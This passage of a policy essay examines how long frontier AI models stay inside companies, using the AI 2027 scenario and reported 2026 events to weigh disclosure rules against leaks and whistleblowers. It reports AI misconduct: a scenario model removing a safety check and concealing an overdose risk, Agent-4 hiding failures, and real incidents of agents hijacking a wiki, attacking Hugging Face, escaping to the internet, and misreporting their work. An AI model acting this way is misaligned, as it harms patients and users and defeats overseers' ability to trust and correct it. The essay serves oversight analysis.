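The release also exposes a danger when a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses its medicines. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the system faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find in the model's records that it had identified the risk of an overdose but had not reported it to the engineers. The company withdraws the model, and Congress requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their frontier models for national security tests. The public would not have had this warning if NeuroMorph had kept Neuro-2 in-house.

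The companies keep their next models internal. NeuroMorph and Elaris put Neuro-3 and Elara-3 to work on their own research in July and August, and OpenBrain has Agent-4 in September. By then OpenBrain's lead has grown from its initial one month. The public learns of the evidence against Agent-4 in October, again from a leaked memo. Competition then largely disappears, as Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph and the President uses emergency powers in November to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

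This second scenario comes from the same project as AI 2027, so it is not independent evidence that close competition would fail to prevent secrecy. It also does little to explain why boards that favoured release in June would behave differently in August, apart from their growing urgency to catch up with OpenBrain. But it does show that Barak's safeguard requires the companies to stay closely matched, remain separate, and keep needing customers throughout the time AI is taking over their research.

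### What a release can leave hidden

A company can compete without selling its best model, as OpenBrain does when it releases Agent-3-mini instead of Agent-3. The incentive Barak describes does force a release, but OpenBrain only has to offer something better than its rivals' products, so the further ahead it is, the more capability it can withhold.

Even when a company releases a model, the version it uses internally may differ from the public one. Stix and colleagues note that developers often disable or restrict some abilities before they sell a model, and train it to refuse harmful requests. The company's own researchers may use a version without these safeguards, and may give it access to the company's code, large amounts of computing power and the systems used to train its successor. A customer who tests the public version cannot tell what the model could do under those conditions.

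### How much progress a short lag hides

Barak's objection depends on the release lag being short. But if research is moving quickly, a company can make a lot of hidden progress even during a short lag. While outsiders wait for a model, its developer uses it to work on the next one, so by release day the company's research is already ahead of the model it is selling.

Hidden progress is the research progress made during the lag, counted in months of progress at the ordinary human pace. If *L* is the lag and *m* is the progress multiplier, then:

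hidden algorithmic progress = *L* × *m*

This counts only better algorithms. With AI 2027's half-and-half assumption about algorithms and computing power:

hidden overall progress = *L* × (0.5*m* + 0.5)

The table applies both formulas to multipliers from the AI Futures Project's scenario.

| Lag | Multiplier, and when OpenBrain has it | Hidden algorithmic progress | Hidden overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
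| Six weeks | 1.5 (early 2026) | 9 weeks, or about 2 months | 7.5 weeks, or just under 2 months |
| Six weeks | 4 (March 2027) | 24 weeks, or about 5.5 months | 15 weeks, or about 3.5 months |
| Six weeks | 10 (June 2027) | 60 weeks, or about 14 months | 33 weeks, or about 7.5 months |
| One month | 50 (September 2027) | 50 months, or just over 4 years | 25.5 months, or just over 2 years |

A six-week lag would matter little in early 2026, because OpenBrain would have made about six weeks of progress in that time even without AI. By June 2027, the same lag hides more than a year of algorithmic progress. In September, when OpenBrain has Agent-4, a one-month lag hides more than four years of progress.

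In the story, four months pass between Agent-3 and Agent-3-mini. The multiplier rises from 4 to 10 between March and June, so this lag hides between 16 and 40 months of algorithmic progress, or 10 to 22 months of overall progress. At the early 2026 multiplier, the same lag would have hidden 6 months of algorithmic progress.

For a multiplier of 10, AI 2027 rounds the overall speed-up to about 5, and Alexander gives the same figure. The formula gives 5.5 because it includes ordinary growth in computing power, and without that growth it would give exactly 5. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty about the multiplier itself.

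These months measure research, and because of diminishing returns they do not all bring the same gain in ability. In the scenario, Agent-4 will soon reach the limits of its own design. So although the table puts the hidden model four years ahead of the public one, the gap in ability may be smaller than the gap between a 2023 model and a 2027 model.

To keep the public equally well informed, companies would have to release models faster as the multiplier rises. A six-week lag at a multiplier of 1.5 hides nine weeks of algorithmic progress. To hide no more than that, a company would have to release each model within about six days at a multiplier of 10 and about 30 hours at a multiplier of 50.

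No company could test a model thoroughly in 30 hours. At a multiplier of 50, even a week of testing before release, which is all that outside evaluators get with Agent-3-mini, would keep almost a year's worth of algorithmic progress hidden from the public. Barak wants both frequent releases and thorough safety testing, which are compatible while research moves at roughly its present speed. In an intelligence explosion, a company would have to choose between them. While testing a model, it could still tell the public what the model can do.

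### Lag, multiplier and margin

Much of the disagreement about the lag is therefore about the multiplier. If progress stays on METR's trend, as Barak expects, and the multiplier remains around 1.5 or 2, he is right that a lag of a month or two hides only a few months of progress and that successive models differ by small steps. But at a multiplier of 10, even a company that released a model every six weeks would advance by more than a year of human research with each release.

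Sceptics have a serious reason to expect a low multiplier, because researchers need computing power for experiments and extra AI workers do not supply it. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that smarter and faster researchers get more out of the same chips, and that many small gains add up. When the AI 2027 team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no more computing power, most said somewhat faster. Their answers support a multiplier above 1 but are weak evidence for 10 or 50. The higher numbers depend on the gains compounding as each model helps to build a better one.

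Under the half-and-half assumption, the team's more recent estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4. At that rate, six weeks would hide a little over three months of algorithmic progress, which is more than in the story's early 2026 but far less than in its summer of 2027.

The leader's margin over its rivals limits how long it can withhold a model without losing customers. Suppose the leader is one month ahead, and its closest rival releases each model one month after building it. For two months, no other company sells a model as good as the leader's new one. Withholding the model for those two months would hide 3 months of algorithmic progress at a multiplier of 1.5, and 20 months at a multiplier of 10. If the rival also keeps its models in-house, as in the later part of the January 2026 scenario, the margin sets no limit.

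The same lead in calendar time also becomes more valuable as research speeds up. A one-month lead is worth 1.5 months of ordinary algorithmic research at a multiplier of 1.5, and 50 months at a multiplier of 50. Barak's argument applies to companies with models of similar ability. Two companies one month apart have similar models today, but they might not during an intelligence explosion, and the leader would then face the temptation that Barak says a clear leader would feel. Even if Harms is right that the companies will stay within weeks of one another, the leader could have a much better model than anyone else.

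The lead may also grow in calendar time. Suppose one company's multiplier is 10, its rival's is 5, and the rival is 10 months of ordinary research behind. The rival needs two months to reach the leader's present level. If the multipliers do not change, the gap grows by 5 months of ordinary research every month. After three months the gap is 25 months of ordinary research, which the rival needs five months to cover. But if the rival's multiplier rises along the same path as the leader's, a little later, the lead in calendar time stays constant. The slipstream is therefore important to Harms's argument, because conversations, job changes and published papers would help the rival build the models that raise its own multiplier.

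Outsiders can compare companies' products to estimate how close their public models are, but they cannot see whether one company has a much better model in-house, when it began using that model, or how much faster its research has become. The claim that competition prevents dangerous secrecy therefore rests on facts that only the companies know. If companies published the date they began using each model internally and an estimate of how much it speeds up research, the public could check that claim without learning how the companies built their models.

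## How long real frontier models have stayed inside companies

For each model, the table gives the date of the earliest sign that a company had it, the date the company announced what the model could do, and the date the general public could use it. AI companies publish some of these dates, but rarely all three for the same model.

| Model | Earliest sign of it inside the company | Company announces the capability | General release | Disclosure lag | Release lag |
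|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | About 7 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Unknown | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | Unknown | At least 4 months, less a few days |
| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | Unknown | 19 July 2025 | Unknown | A few days for the contest result, unknown for the ability | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026, internal use | 7 April 2026 | Unknown; selected partners only from April | About 6 weeks | More than 6 weeks |
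| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Unknown | By 1 September 2026 | September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Unknown | By 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 at the earliest | Unknown | At least 2 weeks |
| Models behind the October proofs (OpenAI) | Unknown; one proof dates from 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | Unknown | 8 days for that proof, unknown for the ability | Unknown |
| Internal research model (Anthropic) | Unknown; its main discovery dates from 16 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | Unknown | 10 days for the discovery, unknown for the ability | Unknown |

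Only GPT-4 has a complete row, and even that row uses the end of training as its first date, because OpenAI did not say when its staff began using the model.

### From GPT-4 to the olympiad model

OpenAI said it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it. On the day GPT-4 launched, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing chatbot was already running on the model. Some users had had access to the chatbot since February, about five weeks before Microsoft confirmed this.

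OpenAI published impressive test results for o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in December 2024. It released a smaller version, o3-mini, in January 2025 and the full o3 in April. As OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini, OpenAI released the smaller model first, but it had already told the public about the stronger one.

Cost was probably part of the reason for the delay. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from late 2025, scored 90.5 per cent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 at roughly 390 times lower cost than the December 2024 preview of o3. A company may be able to demonstrate an ability long before it can sell it at a price many customers would pay, so a long delay isn't always a sign of secrecy.

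The olympiad model is a clearer case of a company holding something back. On 19 July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. Fewer than 9 per cent of human contestants reach gold-medal standard.

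OpenAI announced its gold medal result at the International Math Olympiad in the same week that the contestants sat the exam. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July before sharing their results, but OpenAI did so nine days early. In this case, the wish for credit led OpenAI to disclose its result sooner than the organisers wanted.

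Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was a general-purpose system and that the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability "for many months". GPT-5 was about to come out, and a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, inferred that it might be well behind what OpenAI had internally, as Altman had more or less said. People who followed the news knew that a stronger model existed and roughly how good it was at mathematics, but not what else it could do or how OpenAI was using it.

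### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates of any recent model. According to its system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, signs of unusual ability appeared during training. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting staff use an early version widely. Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, it announced the model and gave it to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

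The company restricted access because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major kind of operating system and web browser it was tried on. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls it the first model since GPT-2 in 2019 that a company initially withheld from the public entirely, and he thinks a general release would have caused chaos. The olympiad model might count as an earlier example, but OpenAI described it as an experiment.

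In January 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain also withholds a model that is good at hacking, and it does not disclose what the model can do. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but published a detailed account of its abilities, along with the results of the company's own tests for misalignment. METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had tested the model before the announcement. So a company can protect the public from a dangerous model and still inform them about it, as Kokotajlo argued in 2025.

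The six weeks before the announcement are less reassuring, because Anthropic's newest public risk report described a weaker model than the one its staff were using. Anthropic publishes these reports regularly, and the latest at the time discussed nothing more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

Outsiders also couldn't have guessed the difference from the products on sale. In earlier work on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a later test, though that test left out some of the browser's usual defences. At least for hacking, this was a bigger step between models than the small ones Boaz Barak expects.

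OpenAI disclosed a similar capability before it released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that the model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety plan. OpenAI had already warned that this might happen. Dean Ball and Kokotajlo's first proposal in 2024 was for companies to announce this kind of milestone. But nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how promptly it made the announcement without knowing when it first saw the capability.

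### The proofs of October 2026

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in computer science. Under the conjecture, the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once.

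Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the discovery to "an internal research Claude model" but does not name the model or say when the company began using it. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, dates the core discovery to 16 October. The algorithm is extraordinary evidence of what Anthropic's internal model can do, though it has no practical use for now because it beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

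OpenAI announced two other results on the same day, one in harmonic analysis and one in quantum field theory. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as raw research data. The company had asked outside experts to organise groups to study them, and the experts advised on how to release each result. This work with the experts presumably took up some of the eight days between the harmonic analysis proof and its publication.

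The lags of eight and ten days measure how long the companies kept the theorems to themselves, not how long they had models that could prove such theorems. If Anthropic had finished its research model in July, the lag in disclosing the model's mathematical ability would be about three months, even though the company announced the proof within ten days of finding it.

The double announcement also gives outsiders a rare comparison of the companies' internal models. Critics of AI 2027 usually judge the race by the products on sale, since those are what people can test. The two companies reached the same major result with models they were using for research, and announced it on the same day. That supports Max Harms's view that the leaders are close together. However, a single problem is a small sample, and the two models may differ a lot in other work, such as designing AI experiments.

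### Kokotajlo's guess of 3 to 9 months

In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo guessed that the disclosure lag, the time before the public hears of a new frontier capability, was usually 3 to 9 months. GPT-4 fits that range, at about seven months. The lag for Mythos Preview was half his three-month minimum, and the companies announced the October proofs within days.

The comparison is a little unfair to him. He counts from when a capability first exists, whereas the dates companies publish usually mark the start of internal use or a particular discovery. Mythos Preview was already showing signs of its ability during training, so by his measure its disclosure lag was longer than six weeks. The date the capability first existed is missing for the olympiad model, o3, Astra and the October models, so the lag for any of them could fall within his range.

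The cases are also biased in a way that better dates wouldn't fix. The table can include a model only after its developer, or somebody else, has told the public about it. It would omit a capability that a company noticed a year ago and has never mentioned, even though that capability would have the longest disclosure lag. The average lag for known cases will therefore be too short, by an amount nobody outside the companies can estimate.

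Companies also have more reason to announce some abilities than others. A mathematical proof brings prestige, and publishing it reveals little about how to build the model. Anthropic had to tell its partners about Mythos Preview's hacking ability so that they could repair their software. A company has less reason to announce that AI has doubled the speed of its research, since the news might alarm the government or show rivals where to invest. If a company doesn't report such a speed-up, outsiders cannot tell whether one has occurred.

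Kokotajlo's critics still have one good argument from the record so far. He expected secrecy to increase as AGI came closer, but between 2023 and 2026, as companies became much more powerful and had more to hide, they repeatedly described unreleased models in public, sometimes in great detail. However, none of them had OpenBrain's combination of a superhuman coder and a lead of several months.

### The pace of releases in autumn 2026

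Competing companies released models in quick succession in autumn 2026. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The pace was slower even in late 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four weeks after GPT-5.1.

The best products were also close in ability. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an assessment by an independent testing firm, gave Argon 53 on its intelligence index at the end of September, the same as GPT-6 Astra and one point more than GPT-6.1 Sol. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of performance on many tests. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169. By 17 November Epoch AI had reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched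 Fable 5.2.

The best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's five-point lead equaled roughly four months of progress at that rate. The lead lasted about a week, which fits Barak's argument about competition.

But OpenAI can't have built GPT-6.2 Astra in the eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, so it must have had at least an advanced version of the model while Anthropic led the public rankings. A new model's successor often already exists when customers get the model. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, came out only seven days after GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI must have had at least an advanced version of it when GPT-6 Sol was released.

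Google co-founder Sergey Brin, discussing how the company developed Argon, said that by the time people saw the video about its launch, Google would already be several models further along internally. Business Insider reported the remark, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed it in *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026). Brin did not say how much better those later models were, and some may have been minor versions or failed experiments.

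Google's products in August also gave a poor idea of where it would stand by October. Argon was its first large proprietary model in more than seven months. In that time Google had released only models from its cheaper Flash range, and The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* described the company as having fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Argon then scored 23 points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Google's previous large model and 12 points higher than the latest Flash.

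### How much AI speeds up the companies' research

How much progress these lags hid depends on the progress multiplier. The real companies have published more about it than OpenBrain ever does in AI 2027, but their statements are hard to reconcile.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some of the work, and humans were still involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the report says AI writes more than 75 per cent of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, but about 88 per cent of changes needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

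In the discussion Google shared that same month, Brin said AI development at the company was speeding up and its models had begun helping to build their successors. Vihan Jain, who leads this work on Gemini, joked that the speedup was clear when researchers stopped asking for raw chips and started asking for a bigger allowance of Argon. On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, was a major factor in the company's recent gains and faster launches. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process could run without people.

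These statements may all be true. AI could save Google's engineers a lot of time on code and testing, and help them release products sooner, while the search for better algorithms still has to wait for experiments to finish. The report also covers the period up to September, and Kavukcuoglu was speaking two months later. But where each statement was made probably matters too. An executive who wants to impress customers and recruits has a reason to talk up self-improvement, while a company that reported a large acceleration in a safety report might have to take expensive precautions. A published multiplier, with the method behind it, would be more useful than either kind of statement.

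"Recursive self-improvement" is a vague term. In 2026, Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI risk, interviewed researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Most of them expected recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months, but Sergey Brin thought Google had already started.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that technical staff estimated the model made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic put its overall research speed-up at less than twofold, because testing new ideas at scale takes computing power and each extra unit of researchers' work yields less than the last. It estimated that doubling overall progress would require another tenfold increase in staff productivity, to about 40 times the level without AI.

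Those two figures give a more precise estimate if overall progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' productivity (speed-up = productivity^*e*). If a 40-fold productivity gain doubles the speed of progress, then *e* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain gives a speed-up of about 1.3. AI 2027 assumes that algorithms supply half of all progress, so this corresponds to a progress multiplier of about 1.6, close to OpenBrain's 1.5 in early 2026. With overall progress at 1.3 times the ordinary pace, the six weeks for which Anthropic kept quiet about Mythos Preview would have hidden only about eight weeks of ordinary progress.

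There was some evidence of faster progress. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index showed its models improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison began. The company attributed this to specific advances that human researchers made without much help from the AI models of the time. It interviewed the people involved and followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself. In each case, the model's contribution turned out to be smaller than staff had first thought, or of a different kind.

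Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details of the advances were sensitive. External reviewers saw more than the public did. METR's redacted October assessment was also hard to substantiate in public. Outsiders can therefore check far more about what Mythos Preview does to a web browser than about the pace of research inside the company.

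The two assessments also suggest that the answer was changing quickly. In April Anthropic thought AI had contributed little to its recent acceleration. By September, according to cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing that AI progress had become noticeably faster since the summer, partly because AI was helping to develop its successors. In October METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. The methods differ, so the change from about 1.3 to METR's figure is not a measured trend, but it does make a report from April a poor guide to November.

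Even a completely open company would learn its multiplier late. The improvement in Mythos Preview reflects how much earlier models helped the people who built it. Mythos Preview's own effect on the speed of research will be visible only in later models. Anthropic made this point in the system card and was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any previous model.

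### What shorter lags do to the trend

Release lags also affect forecasts of when a superhuman coder will arrive. AI 2027's timelines forecast originally used shrinking lags as one argument that progress was accelerating. It cited a rumour that OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, whereas xAI said it released Grok 3 after only one month. The forecasters thought that accounting for this change would tilt the trend further towards faster-than-exponential growth.

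The blogger titotal objected that the argument supports the opposite conclusion. METR tests models when they come out, so its graph shows when the public got each ability. If companies release models sooner and sooner after building them, the dates on the graph move closer together, and progress looks faster than it was inside the companies.

Suppose a company finishes one model in January and releases it seven months later, in August. It finishes a second model two years after the first and releases it a month later, in February. If the second model can handle tasks eight times as long, the length has doubled three times. This took 24 months inside the company, or 8 months per doubling, but the public graph shows 18 months, or 6 months per doubling. The shorter release delay alone makes the published trend a third too fast.

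This could explain part of the recent acceleration in METR's figures, which AI 2027 relied on, but it is hard to know how much. A lag that shrinks at a steady rate makes the whole line steeper without bending it, so the effect on the curve's shape depends on when the lag began to shrink. GPT-4 may also have been less capable at the end of pretraining than on release, since OpenAI spent the months in between improving it. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted the objection and agreed to remove the argument, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

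Kokotajlo himself expects companies to keep their models internal for longer near AGI, which would produce the opposite error by spreading out the dates on the public graph. In the example, a company that released its first model after one month and its second after seven would appear to take 10 months per doubling instead of 8. Outsiders who relied on published test results would then think progress was slowing just as companies began to hide more of it.

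## Whether leaks can take the place of a disclosure rule

If companies publish less as they approach AGI, the public may have to learn about their systems from employees. In AI 2027, the public learns about Agent-4 only through the leaked memo. Congress and the White House act soon afterwards, so a sceptic might conclude that protecting whistleblowers would work as well as a disclosure law and burden companies less.

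### The leak in AI 2027

A leak requires someone willing to take the risk. By October OpenBrain has fired or sidelined employees it thought might become whistleblowers, and the government has wiretapped others. The silo has only ten alignment researchers. If each had, say, a 5 per cent chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent. With five researchers, it would be about 23 per cent. A company can therefore make a leak much less likely by trusting fewer people, and it needs fewer people as AI does more of the research.

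The leak also comes late. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March and sees it covering up failures by April, but the story mentions nobody telling the press about either. An employee is more likely to risk a career over signs that an AI is working against the company than over a test result showing that it codes well. But the test result would have warned the public that research was about to speed up. By September OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, so a memo that took three weeks to reach the newspaper would be three years of progress behind.

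The memo is easy to dismiss because it makes the case of the most worried researchers. In AI 2027, their colleagues answer that the tools for reading Agent-4's internal activity are prone to false alarms, and that Agent-4 could do little harm under monitoring even if it were misaligned. Newspaper readers cannot repeat the tests to see who is right. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots help spread the backlash, which would make it easier to portray the critics as disloyal.

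The leak does have some effect. One American in five now names AI as the country's most important problem, and foreign leaders hold summits demanding a pause. The worried researchers get to brief the new Oversight Committee on their case for stopping all internal use of Agent-4. But less worried researchers and executives brief it too, and the chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes more safety training and monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed. The White House considers replacing him but backs off after intense protests from employees. The committee judging the evidence against Agent-4 is made up of people from OpenBrain and the government, the two institutions that kept the model secret, and nothing obliges them to publish what they find next.

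In AI 2027, fear of a leak is enough to make the company more secretive. It dismisses potential whistleblowers five months before the leak, and the story shows no new crackdown when the leak comes in October. The plot therefore only partly supports the idea that a leak provokes more secrecy and so prevents the next leak.

### How news of misbehaving models came out in 2026

In 2026 several models that OpenAI was training or testing misbehaved, and the public heard about them in different ways.

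| Event | When it happened or OpenAI knew | When the public learned | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents hijack a German wiki | OpenAI knew by June, according to outside researchers | Early September | Outside researchers |
| Agents attack the AI company Hugging Face | OpenAI discovered it on 20 July | July | OpenAI |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks | Late July | 18 August | OpenAI |
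| A research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training again | 20 September | 25 September | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra does badly in alignment tests | Unknown | 28 September | The Wall Street Journal and OpenAI |

Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the September incident in a technical report five days after it happened. The company announced the second pause at the same time. This was quicker than in the summer, when it announced its first pause only after the pause had ended. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

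The Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) quotes an interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Whatever first led the newspaper to the story, OpenAI itself disclosed much of this information.

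These cases are the best evidence against a new law. The public learned of serious faults in unreleased models within days or weeks, without an insider having to steal a memo. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the Hugging Face attack, and has acknowledged dozens of other incidents.

The German wiki is the exception. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) says that OpenAI reportedly knew about the hijacking for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers revealed it. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company when it found out and why it didn't tell anyone. Nolan adds that OpenAI has conceded it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

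OpenAI also decided how much to reveal. METR and Redwood Research had six days for their investigation. When Congressman Greg Casar asked about the July incidents, OpenAI sent details that he thought revealed significant security errors, but it did not release the logs he had requested. Representative Casar's office (2026) called the response insufficient, but his letter alone could not force OpenAI to hand over the logs.

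Most of these incidents also left traces outside the company. Hugging Face could examine its own servers, and anyone investigating the wiki could study what the agents had done there. Agent-4 leaves no such traces, because it does not try to escape and all the evidence against it comes from internal tests. GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest real parallel, but OpenAI was days or weeks from a planned launch and would probably have had to explain the delay eventually. OpenBrain has no launch of Agent-4 to cancel. The record of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a company would volunteer bad news about a model it meant to use only internally.

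### Pressure on people who leave

Kokotajlo knows from experience that speaking out can put an employee's money at risk. He resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and he refused, although he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

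*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces some of the terms. A departing employee had to refrain from disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and anyone who broke the agreement could be liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur. An employee could break the non-disparagement term without revealing any secret, by telling a journalist that the company was careless. While such agreements were common, outsiders could not take former employees' silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

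After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take equity from people who had refused to sign. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit documents had mentioned cancelling equity and said the company was changing them. In a letter later that year, Senator Schatz's office pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

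In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat printed the full text. The signatories argue that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they write, employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable. They ask companies to do four things:

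1. Stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
2. Set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let employees criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Refrain from punishing people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The signatories agree that once an anonymous channel exists, employees should use it first. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so anonymously.

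In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton questioned why the whistleblowers offered so few details. Insiders who speak only in general terms are easy to ignore, but those who give specifics may break a confidentiality agreement or help a rival. A disclosure rule would spare them this choice, because legislators would decide in advance which facts a company had to publish.

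Open dissent has since become more common. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed a petition for slower development of the most advanced AI. But stating an opinion in a petition is much safer than revealing a test result.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work depended on.

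A week later the three replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked.

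According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing intellectual property and calls the stated reasons a pretext. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking to The Information, which on 1 September had reported concerns about how well anyone could monitor the Astra model.

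OpenAI rejects this account, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns.

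OpenAI had reasons to worry about security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal, which they deny. Police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its specific allegations or the evidence for them. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule about information while trying to make AI safer, and a company can apply such a rule more strictly to people it finds inconvenient.

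In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz describes a similar case from 2024. OpenAI fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent board members a memo criticising its security, and accused him of leaking. He said the "leak" was a planning document on safety that he had shown to three outside researchers for comment, and that this was normal practice at the time. Mowshowitz warns that this is only Aschenbrenner's side.

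Whatever happened in October, the dismissals may have discouraged others. Korbak and colleagues write that if people can now be fired for conduct that was considered normal a month earlier, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the effect. But vague rules would plausibly silence cautious employees first, including those who would have been most careful about what they revealed. The three do not describe themselves as leakers. They say they were talking to outsiders as part of their work. An arrangement that relies on evaluators inside companies therefore also depends on employees being free to answer the evaluators' questions.

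### What the law protects

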